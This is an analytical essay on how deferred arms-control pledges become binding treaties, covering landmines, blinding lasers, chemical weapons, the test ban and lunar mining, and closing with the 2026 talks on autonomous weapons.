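O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, proposes a resource agreement under Article 11 as an alternative to the approach of the Accords. The parties could write one now, but it would bind none of the leading space powers unless they joined. A working group of the UN space committee is due to propose principles on space resources in 2027, and these will be recommendations. Governments with space industries evidently thought lunar mining close enough to legislate for in 2015. The states that had promised to act when mining was close did nothing, and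 by then they had little influence over anyone who might mine.

### Landmines and the move to Ottawa

At the UN General Assembly in September 1994, President Clinton called for negotiations to control anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution that sought their "eventual elimination" and said states could move towards this goal most effectively as viable alternatives became available. The resolution did not define "viable" or specify who would decide whether an alternative qualified.

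A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated in stages from September 1995 to May 1996. It worked by consensus, and states that used many mines would not accept a ban. The conference instead adopted a revised protocol that required anti-personnel mines to be detectable. At least 90% of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up had to leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. States could delay complying with some of these rules for nine years.

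Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996, a month after the General Assembly adopted the test ban that India had blocked in Geneva. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Axworthy ended the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Campaign groups took part throughout, and governments that opposed a total ban could not stop the others from writing one.

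The new talks also dropped the condition about alternatives. In a 1996 study for the Red Cross, a retired British brigadier had examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. If he was right, most armies could give up the mines without waiting for a replacement.

The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997. It asked for an exception for Korea, where mines helped defend the South, and for nine years to find substitutes. It also wanted to keep "mixed systems", which scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from clearing them. The other delegations refused, and the Americans did not sign. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and allows no reservations. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed it. It needed ratification by any 40 countries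 and took effect on 1 March 1999.

Critics of the Ottawa approach argued that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would miss many of the world's mines. The Conference on Disarmament, which had all three as members and worked by consensus, offered no better treaty. The United States tried to negotiate a ban on mine exports there, but Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy* (2000) reports that those efforts had failed since 1997 and that members could not even agree to appoint a coordinator for the subject.

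The ban also seems to have influenced some states that stayed out. Human Rights Watch counted 16 countries still producing anti-personnel mines in 2000, down from 54. Parties have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift. The treaty completed three of the four steps of conversion in under three years but has never completed the fourth.

### The American search for alternatives

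*U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, reports that when Clinton declined to sign the landmine ban in September 1997, he told the Pentagon to develop alternatives by 2003, or by 2006 for Korea, the period that American negotiators had requested in Oslo. In May 1998 his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, went further, writing to Senator Patrick Leahy that the United States would sign the treaty by 2006 "if we succeed in identifying and fielding suitable alternatives".

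This pledge had a date and a budget, but the Pentagon decided what counted as "suitable". Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that they considered 2003 a deadline and 2006 only an objective, and that the search for a replacement for mixed systems had no deadline. The Pentagon based its case for mines in Korea on war games whose assumptions it did not publish. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American forces there, thought the mines had minimal value and got in the way of his own troops.

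The government did look for substitutes. On his last full day in office, in January 2001, Clinton (2001) reported in *Statement on Landmines* that $970 million had been budgeted for the work. But he left decisions on two of the main projects to his successor. One was an artillery shell that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, so the treaty would have banned it. The other was an explosive that a soldier would decide when to set off. The treaty would have allowed that, but the designers also wanted a switch that would let the explosive go off by itself.

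In February 2004 the Bush administration withdrew the pledge, two years before its target date. Its fact sheet, *New United States Policy on Landmines* (2004), argued that no other weapon could do everything that landmines did. By that standard, only another landmine could be a suitable alternative. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Announces New Landmines Policy* reports that Joseph Collins, a Pentagon official, said nobody could predict whom the United States would fight next, or where. He was right, but this will be true whenever the question is raised. The United States had also just invaded Iraq without using anti-personnel mines.

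Mine technology had improved, but not in the way Clinton's pledge required. Nearly all of the roughly 15 million "smart" mines in the American arsenal would destroy themselves within 15 days, and officials said the mechanism had never failed in more than 60,000 tests. The Bush administration promised to give up the older, long-lasting mines after 2010 and keep the smart ones, arguing that this dealt with the danger to civilians. The smart mines therefore made it easier for the United States to stay out of the treaty. The treaty's supporters replied that a mine that lasts 15 days can still kill a farmer on the first day, and that poorer armies would not give up cheap mines while a rich one kept expensive ones.

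American policy has kept changing since then:

| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Join by 2006 if suitable alternatives are in service |
| 2004 | Bush | Stay out, but keep only self-destructing mines after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside Korea, and work towards joining |
| 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside Korea, and work towards joining |
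| 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |

Biden's government nevertheless sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Most recently, the Department of War (2025) issued a memo and an interim policy that let regional commanders authorise the use of such mines. The department still rules out mines that do not destroy themselves.

The Pentagon's pledge on cluster munitions had a much clearer condition, which anyone with the test results could have checked. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which don't explode at first and can kill people later. In 2008, while other governments were agreeing a treaty to ban most of them, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the US armed forces to stop using, by the end of 2018, any type that left more than 1% of its bombs unexploded. In November 2017, the Pentagon dropped the deadline because it did not have enough replacements.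 In 2023, the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells with a failure rate that officials put at up to 2.35%.

The landmine and cluster munition pledges both failed, though the first had a vague condition and the second a precise one. The Pentagon decided what it needed, and a new administration could cancel either pledge without asking any other government. The clear number in the cluster munition pledge made its reversal easier for outsiders to see but no harder to carry out.

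Finland made a similar promise and kept it, though late. In September 2004 it postponed its target date for joining the mine treaty from 2006 to 2012. Human Rights Watch (2004) reported hearing that the February announcement by the United States had made the delay easier. Finland then set aside money for other weapons and joined in 2012. Unlike the United States, it was under pressure from the other members of the European Union, all of which had signed.

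### Leaving the mine treaty

Finland has since left the Mine Ban Treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its government and those of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland concluded that they needed landmines again. The three Baltic states filed their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

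Most of the five had joined when Russia seemed less dangerous. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*). The treaty did not make their membership depend on Russia's conduct, but their governments' judgement of the threat plainly mattered more than whether engineers had found a substitute for mines. Russia never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

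Ukraine is a party but cannot leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied in December that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine has also used mines, according to the campaigners' annual survey, summarised in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The survey recorded 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty during the survey period, and 162 states remain in it.

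These departures are a serious setback, but they also show what a binding obligation adds. An American administration can change its mine policy by memo at any time, while the five European states had to give formal notice, state their reasons and wait six months before leaving the treaty. The treaty's rules still apply to Ukraine, whether or not it follows them.

### Blinding lasers and the problem of timing

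It is hard to make a pledge take effect when a technology is ready, or "ripe", because governments tend to become less willing to give something up as their interest in it grows. Before a weapon works, few officials spend time on it, and nobody can be sure what a rule should cover. Once it works, the states that have it know what they would lose. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia accepted a ban on bombing from balloons in 1899, but none of them signed its renewal in 1907, after aircraft had improved.

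The people who judge whether a weapon is ready also tend to have an interest in the answer. Engineers and officers working on it know best how close it is, and outsiders can seldom check. The engineers and officers can keep saying that it is too early to regulate the weapon, and then say that the armed forces depend on it.

Blinding lasers are the best evidence against this pessimistic view. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the Red Cross held meetings of experts from 1989 to 1991, when no army was known to have used such a weapon. The review conference that could not agree on landmines adopted a protocol on lasers at its Vienna session on 13 October 1995. The protocol bans using laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It took effect in 1998 and now has more than 100 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

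States did have something to lose. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale in 1995. The Pentagon opposed a ban until that September, then changed its policy and cancelled the rifle laser. Prototypes existed, which made the danger easy to describe, but no army had bought the weapon in large numbers or built its plans around it.

The ban also required armies to give up little. It covers only weapons designed to blind people, so armies kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes injure eyes by accident. Military planners had reason to fear that others would use a cheap blinding weapon, since their own soldiers would have no good protection against it. The drafters could also define the weapon by its purpose, so the definition will not go out of date as lasers improve.

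Sceptics can fairly argue that governments gave up blinding lasers because they did not much want them. The balloon ban came at a similarly early stage and failed, and aircraft turned out to be far more useful. The laser case therefore shows that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, but not that they would ban one that promised a decisive advantage.

The two bans also differed in what happened if governments did nothing. The 1899 ban lapsed after five years, and France and Germany avoided its renewal by not signing the next one. The laser protocol has no expiry date, so a party that wants the weapon must give a year's notice before leaving. Under the Moon Agreement, if governments did nothing, there would be no mining rules.

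## What turned pledges into obligations: comparing the cases

The table compares seven deferred pledges. The last column shows the years from the pledge to a treaty's entry into force, or to 2026 if no treaty has entered into force.

| Case | Pledge | Condition | Who judged it | Deadline | Interim restraint | Step reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1972 | Talks must succeed, which came to mean agreeing on inspections | The negotiating governments, above all the American and Soviet ones | None | American production halt until 1987 | All four | 25 |
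| Nuclear test ban | 1963 | Cheating must be detectable | Each nuclear power for itself | None until 1995, then the end of 1996 | Moratoriums from 1958 to 1961 and in the 1990s | Agreed text | 63, still running |
| Biological verification | 1994 | Checks must be effective and acceptable | All parties, by consensus | None, then a 2025 target set in 2022 | The weapons were already illegal | Negotiating mandate | 32, still running |
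| Fissile material | 1993 | Members must settle scope and linked issues | The Conference on Disarmament, by consensus | None | Halts by four nuclear powers | Negotiating mandate | 33, still running |
| Nuclear disarmament | 1968 | Talks must succeed | The nuclear powers | None | US and Russian limits, until 2026 | Entry into force of a ban that no nuclear power joined | 58, still running for the nuclear powers |
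| Landmines | 1994 | Viable alternatives must exist | Each government | None, then December 1997 | None in common | Entry into force, without the United States, Russia or China | 4 |
| Lunar mining | 1979 | Mining must be about to become feasible | The treaty's parties, by majority | None | Disputed | None | 47, still running |

The length of each wait depends on the starting date. UNODA puts the chemical negotiations at 12 years, less than half the time counted from the pledge, while the wait for the test ban is longer if the count starts with Eisenhower in 1958. Five of the seven waits are still unfinished, so they will get longer.

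No single factor separates the successes from the failures. The chemical pledge went furthest, though it had no deadline. Four of the largest producers of fissile material have kept their production halted for decades, yet the talks have made almost no progress. The landmine pledge became binding fastest, but only after its supporters dropped the condition.

### The sceptic's argument

Someone who distrusts deferred pledges can argue as follows:

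1. A deferred pledge earns a government credit and costs it nothing.
2. The governments that a treaty would restrict decide whether the condition has been met.
3. They will therefore accept the treaty only when their interests change.
4. Once their interests have changed they would agree to a treaty anyway, so the pledge did not cause it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, takes a similar view. It ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals" and cites the strategist Colin Gray. His book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* came out in 1992, the year negotiators finished the chemical weapons treaty. The treaty does not refute Gray, because the countries with the largest chemical weapons stockpiles no longer considered the weapons critical.

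Vague pledges put almost no political pressure on the governments that make them. The 1963 preamble promised an end to all tests, yet Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs more underground tests that same summer and suffered very little for it. The pressure rises when outsiders can see who is to blame for a failure. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) cites John W. Evans's account of the world trade talks of the 1960s, in which delay increased the political damage to any government that seemed to be causing a breakdown. France felt this kind of pressure in 1995, when it announced new tests a month after joining the promise of a test ban by 1996, and then came out for a ban without exceptions. Pakistan has openly blocked the fissile material talks since 2010 and has not given way, so the pressure may be real but too weak to matter.

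In almost every case, the governments concerned judge for themselves whether the condition has been met. The Moon Agreement lets a majority of its parties decide, but none of the leading space powers joined it.

It also mattered which part of a government made the decision. The Pentagon judged whether substitutes for landmines were suitable, and it never found that they were. American testing ended after Congress set a date that the president disliked. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the Soviet leadership decided that its generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them. Conditions seem to be easier to meet when the officials who run the weapon do not make the final decision.

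The claim that pledges become binding only when governments' interests change can become circular. If the only evidence of a change is that a government signed, no case could count against the claim. Chemical weapons offer separate evidence, since by 1991 the United States had other ways to deter a chemical attack and had just won a war without using chemical weapons. For the test ban, the separate evidence is the American law of 1992, which came before the negotiations. Landmines fit the claim less well. Most of the states that signed in 1997 had no less use for mines than in 1994, but the campaign and the Red Cross study had helped persuade them that mines were worth less than their generals had assumed.

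### What the waiting years produced

The sceptic's argument is weakest in its last step, the claim that the pledge did not cause the treaty, because some of the work done during the wait made a treaty quicker to finish.

The chemical weapons case has the best evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, the United States presented a paper in June 1983 showing how inspectors and instruments could monitor the destruction of stockpiles. That November, 50 diplomats from 30 countries attended a workshop at Tooele, Utah, where the US Army had a test plant for destroying the weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies, except Romania, declined to attend. The American draft treaty followed in April 1984, and the trial inspections a few years later.

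After Washington gave up its last two conditions in May 1991, negotiators finished the text in only 15 months, which they could not have done without a draft and some experience of inspections. If the talks had started from nothing in 1991 and taken the same 12 years, they would have ended in 2003, two years after the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol. They would probably have gone faster in the friendlier 1990s, but the opportunity did not last long. After the signing, a Preparatory Commission wrote detailed procedures for the treaty's inspectors, as UNODA notes, so the new organisation did not start from nothing in 1997.

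The test ban also drew on decades of earlier work, though governments would arguably have paid for much of the seismology anyway, because they wanted to know what their rivals were testing. The treaty's own network of monitoring stations is a clearer contribution, since it exists because governments agreed on a text. It detected the North Korean test of 2006 even though the treaty was not in force.

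A deadline can give other states something to hold a government to. The states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the NPT in return for a 1996 deadline for the test ban, which gave them grounds to complain if it was missed.

Preparation helps little if the largest holders stay unwilling. VEREX's 21 measures and Tóth's 200-page protocol have not led to any biological inspections. A partial success can also reduce demand for a full one. The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. This dealt with fallout, the public's main complaint, and the three governments went on testing for almost thirty years.

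The pledges therefore seem to have affected how quickly governments could act once they were willing, but there is much less evidence that the pledges made them willing.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors would spy no matter what anyone promised. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," he said, according to Fearon. Coe and Vaynman based their theory of arms control on this problem.

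In one model, a state could secretly build a weapon while another watches it. Any deal between them must give the watching state a good enough chance of catching cheating to deter it. But the inspections must not expose so many of the inspected state's weaknesses that the watching state would do better to break the deal and exploit them.

Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the requirement about catching cheats is

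(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon in a given year, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect the programme in a year when it produces no weapon. S is the saving from a deal, and the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon, compared with the punishment for being caught, and k is the yearly cost of the programme. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the net gain from cheating.

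Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success each year, inspectors need a 39% chance of catching it. If the chance of success is 20%, they need a 94% chance. A weapon that a state can build twice as fast may therefore need far more intrusive inspections. If the inspected state can safely tolerate only enough access for a 60% chance of detection, a deal is possible over the slower weapon but not the faster one.

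Chemical inspections were easier to agree on than biological ones, partly because bacteria multiply overnight and a swab can reveal a company's secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to limit a technology's military use without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles. It then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The chemical talks also moved from the "open invitation" of 1984 to inspections in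 which the host can cover up sensitive equipment.

The theory explains the case of fissile material poorly. Coe and Vaynman use a ban on producing it as an example of a limit that is relatively easy to check, because the plants are few, large and slow. Yet the Conference is no closer to a text than it was in 1995, because its members have mostly argued about existing stocks and linked issues.

Their evidence also depends on what officials said about monitoring, and officials may have had other reasons for their positions. Fearon notes that American officers who cited monitoring when they objected to the first strategic arms treaty often simply disliked its terms. The Joint Chiefs' changing objections to a test ban in the 1960s give the same impression.

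### Why a long future can delay agreement

Many political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon accepted this but pointed out that governments must first agree on one of many possible treaties. The longer they expect a treaty to last, the more its exact terms matter, and the longer each government will hold out for better ones.

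Suppose two governments can sign either of two treaties. Each treaty produces a gain of 100 a year, but one splits it 60 to 40 in the first government's favour and the other 60 to 40 in the second's. Without a treaty, each government loses 10 a year. A government that holds out for its preferred treaty gives up 50 a year, the 40 it could have had plus the 10 it is losing, for the chance of an extra 20 a year once the other side concedes. In the version of the model in which neither side concedes immediately, each concedes at a yearly rate equal to the discount rate times 50/20. If both discount the future at 10% a year, each concedes at a rate of 25% a year and the average wait for a treaty is two years. At a discount rate of 2%, the average wait is ten years.

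Fearon applied the idea to the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. He knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet bloc to reach its limit first. In a related laboratory study, *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) found that when bargaining strength can change over time, players reached less efficient bargains if they were more likely to meet again.

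Fearon's theory suits the fissile material talks well. A permanent cut-off would fix each state's position for decades, so it matters a great deal whether the treaty covers existing stocks. Pakistan has also used the delay to produce more plutonium, improving its position.

If the theory is right, governments should find short treaties easier to agree on. The record is mixed. In 1899, a five-year limit made the ban on bombing from balloons acceptable to delegates who would not give up the weapon permanently. But Carter's five-year test ban failed, and so did the 15-year fissile material treaty that the United States proposed in 2006.

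Fearon also explains why some deadlines work. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. In 1967 governments made their key concessions just before the US president's negotiating authority expired, which Washington had not asked Congress to extend. In the following decades governments let even that kind of deadline pass, which suggests that they take a deadline seriously only if missing it will hurt them.

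The risk of exclusion can also shorten the wait, because the others may sign without a government that holds out. But this puts pressure only on states whose absence would not ruin the treaty. Canada could write a landmine treaty without the United States, but nobody could threaten to leave the United States out of a protocol on biological inspections, because the protocol would have been worth much less without it.

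### Shallow treaties and soft law

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warned against judging treaties by how well states comply with them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it is playing easier music. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty requires little change, so states can comply with it without enforcement.

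Deeper agreements need harsher punishment because cheating on them brings larger rewards. In a model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to support a cut of 5%, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

Arms treaties often look shallow by this measure. The second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. The treaties at the end of the Cold War cut much deeper, but Downs and colleagues point out that those cuts are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that was about to disappear.

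The same difficulty affects the chemical treaty. Whether the pledge looks important depends largely on the starting year. The treaty required a large change from US policy in December 1987, when the United States resumed production, but a much smaller one from its policy in May 1991, when Washington had decided it could do without the weapons.

Complying with a treaty can also become harder after states have joined it. The mine ban required little sacrifice from Finland and the Baltic states when Russia seemed less dangerous, but much more after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They gave notice of withdrawal in 2025.

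Downs and colleagues disagree with Coe and Vaynman about the interwar naval treaties. Coe and Vaynman consider the limits on large warships a success, because spies could see a battleship under construction. Downs and colleagues describe serious Japanese violations, including a cruiser 20% over its announced size, and cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of them. Both accounts can be right, because ships are easier to count than to weigh. A government that relies on its own intelligence may therefore notice only the largest violations.

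Other scholars are more hopeful about weak commitments. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, compares agreements by how strongly they oblige states, how precise they are, and how much they delegate to a third party such as a court. Lawyers call agreements that score low on any of these "soft law". Article VI of the NPT creates a legal duty but is vague and appoints no one to judge compliance. The 1995 promise of a test ban had no legal force but set a deadline, and governments finished the treaty text by then.

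Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that uncertainty about how an issue will develop, what partners can do, or how voters will react often prevents states from moving straight to a strong agreement. States therefore go through "way stations" such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few states. The cases include an example of each. The political promise of 1995 led to the test ban text, the vague undertaking of 1972 became the detailed chemical treaty, and the mine ban began with a group of willing states and now has 162 members.

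Governments can also stop at soft law without making a pledge binding. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, expect soft law to develop into hard law mainly where powerful states agree. Where they disagree, states tend to use one kind of law against the other. For example, the United States and its partners used the Artemis Accords to support lunar mining without the Moon Agreement's shared regime.

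### Which explanations fit best

This section ranks six competing explanations for why pledges became obligations, based on how well each fits the cases. The order of the middle ones is a matter of judgement.

A change in the largest holders' interests best explains the chemical weapons case. The Soviet Union gave up its main objections in 1987 and the United States in 1991, and the treaty soon followed. This explanation fits landmines worst, because the largest holders hardly moved but other states produced a treaty in a little over four years. It still accounts for the missing fourth step in that case. No case reached that step without the largest holders' consent, but this is true almost by definition, so the useful evidence is that their change of mind came first.

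**Verification.** The 1963 test ban fits this explanation best, since it covered the tests each side could detect with its own instruments. The fissile material case fits it worst, for the reasons already given. Adequate checks seem necessary when the weapon matters to its holders, but they do little to determine when governments act.

The test ban is the best evidence that a deadline tied to something others want helps turn a pledge into a treaty. The parties to the NPT promised to conclude the ban by 1996 in exchange for the NPT's extension. The same package of decisions called for a fissile material treaty but set no date, and that treaty does not exist. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, but it is a rough one, because the test ban talks were already under way and American law also set 1996 as the year to stop testing. Chemical weapons fit this explanation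 worst, because the pledge to ban them became fully binding without a deadline.

**A change of forum.** A change of forum best explains the landmine case, where a treaty was impossible under the consensus rule and quick outside it. It explains nuclear disarmament least well. Supporters used the General Assembly to get a treaty that is now in force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Moving the test ban to the General Assembly got around India's veto of the text, but the treaty can't take effect until India ratifies it, and India has not. Changing the forum can therefore produce a text, and sometimes bring it into force, but it gives the objectors no new reason to join.

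**Interim restraint** helped the test ban most. Once Congress had limited American tests and set an end date for them, the United States had more to gain from stopping other countries' tests. It works least well for fissile material, because open-ended halts in production have given the largest producers much of what they want without a treaty.

Chemical weapons are again the best evidence that a shock can turn a pledge into an obligation, since the talks revived after the Gulf War of 1991. But the Soviet Union had made its concession on inspections four years earlier, before the attack on Halabja. Biological verification offers the least support, because the anthrax letters of 2001 did not soften American opposition to a protocol. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that even the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack made governments much more willing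 to negotiate.

Political change inside a country may matter more than a shock from outside. Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarized by New Books Network (2026), that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 fits her argument well. New leaders can also end a negotiation, as the Bush administration did with the biological protocol in 2001.

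### What seven cases cannot show

Six explanations, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The causes also occurred together. Around 1990 the Soviet Union had a new leader, a greater willingness to accept inspectors and less reason to compete, so nobody can say how much effect any one would have had without the others.

Only the chemical weapons pledge completed all four steps, so any feature of those talks can look like a cause of success, including the fact that a German chaired them at the end.

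Fearon points out that a study of negotiations leaves out the subjects on which governments never bargained seriously because they expected no deal to be enforceable. Verification may look less important than it is, because the hardest cases never reached a conference. Fearon suggests sampling issues instead of negotiations. For arms control, that would mean starting with a list of weapons and checking whether any government had promised to limit each one, and what happened if none had. Nobody has done this for deferred pledges.

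The cases also can't show what would have happened without a pledge. France and China both took part in the chemical talks before the 1972 treaty obliged them to, which suggests that the talks might have taken place anyway. But both joined talks that other states had started, and at least some of those states had pledged to hold them.

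## The deferred pledges governments have made about AI

Only one of the pledges governments have made about AI, the one on autonomous weapons, has a forum, a drafting group and a date. The rest are statements of principle, appeals or promises by companies. The table compares the main pledges on the points that mattered in the older cases.

| Pledge | What it promises | Condition | Who judges | Deadline | Restraint meanwhile | Step reached |
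|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons mandate, 2026 | To draft an international instrument | Consensus on the text and on whether it binds | All 128 parties | 2028 | None agreed | Part of the first |
| China on autonomous weapons | To support a binding instrument | Conditions must be ripe | China | None | None | None |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | Each government | None | The promise itself | None |
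| Paris Call, 2026 | Outside testing and shared alerts about incidents | Testing "where appropriate" | Each signatory | None | No common limits | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | To hold back models that are too dangerous | Safeguards cannot keep risk below a threshold | Each company | February 2025, for publishing thresholds | Each company's own policy | None, though some domestic laws now cover part of it |

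### Autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which its parties add protocols, such as those on blinding lasers and mines, the most recent in 2003. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties asked their chairman in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties.

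The experts had trouble deciding what a treaty should cover. For decades navies have used guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor choosing each target, and hardly anyone proposes to scrap them. Most supporters of a treaty therefore want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross, for example, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users can't predict.

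In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument, but the group could not agree. The following year the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states, told a review conference in December 2021 that the end of the group's work that year had "disappointed us deeply". In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the group's agenda, so delegates had to meet informally.

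The 2023 mandate of the group of experts on autonomous weapons, for a "set of elements of an instrument", was the group's first to last three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group, and the Netherlands noted that it was asked to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had set their own working group the same target in the same words, and both groups missed it. The experts on autonomous weapons adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister called this an important step in regulating the weapons.

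The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set a more ambitious deadline. In July 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot be used lawfully, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his goal once as a deadline for launching negotiations and once as a hope for a binding deal that year. States did neither. A Secretary-General can't impose a deadline on governments, and this one was not tied to anything they wanted, unlike the 1996 deadline for the test ban, which was part of the bargain over extending the NPT.

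### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. All but Panama had been among the 16 states disappointed in 2021. Germany, also one of the 16, now joined Britain and France in wanting to leave the instrument's legal status open. Peru proposed a two-year plan. The United States wanted five years of work towards a non-binding text.

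Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, it also argued in a 2024 paper, which it cited again at the conference, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The claims about existing law can both be true. An army that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians breaks the law whether a person or a program chose the target, but the law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about what a weapon will attack, or how long the weapon may search.

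Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and that delegates spent hours on a handful of words on the last night. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", and Thöni said delegates settled on "elaborate" instead (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

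Under the result, the experts will draft an international instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The period is the same as Peru's, and Britain, France and Germany had asked for the legal status to be left open. The parties will decide on legal status only after the drafting is over, and any one of them can then refuse a binding text. They did not agree to a moratorium for the two years. Fighting in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East had increased alarm about these weapons, though activists told ABC News that armies had so far used drones that strike independently in only some instances.

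This completes part of the first step of conversion. The parties have authorised drafting and named what it should produce, but they have not agreed that the result will be a treaty.

Once adopted, a protocol to this convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, so no single state can hold it up the way any of the 44 listed states can hold up the test ban. It binds only the states that accept it, so the United States and Russia could let others write one and stay out. They probably oppose one anyway because a treaty can make a weapon politically damaging even for states that haven't joined, as the mine ban seems to have done. They may also expect allies and arms customers to ask them to comply.

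### How many states want a treaty?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite large counts of states, but these counts measure different things. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. A government that is only open to negotiating has promised nothing, so the number of firm supporters is probably lower than 98.

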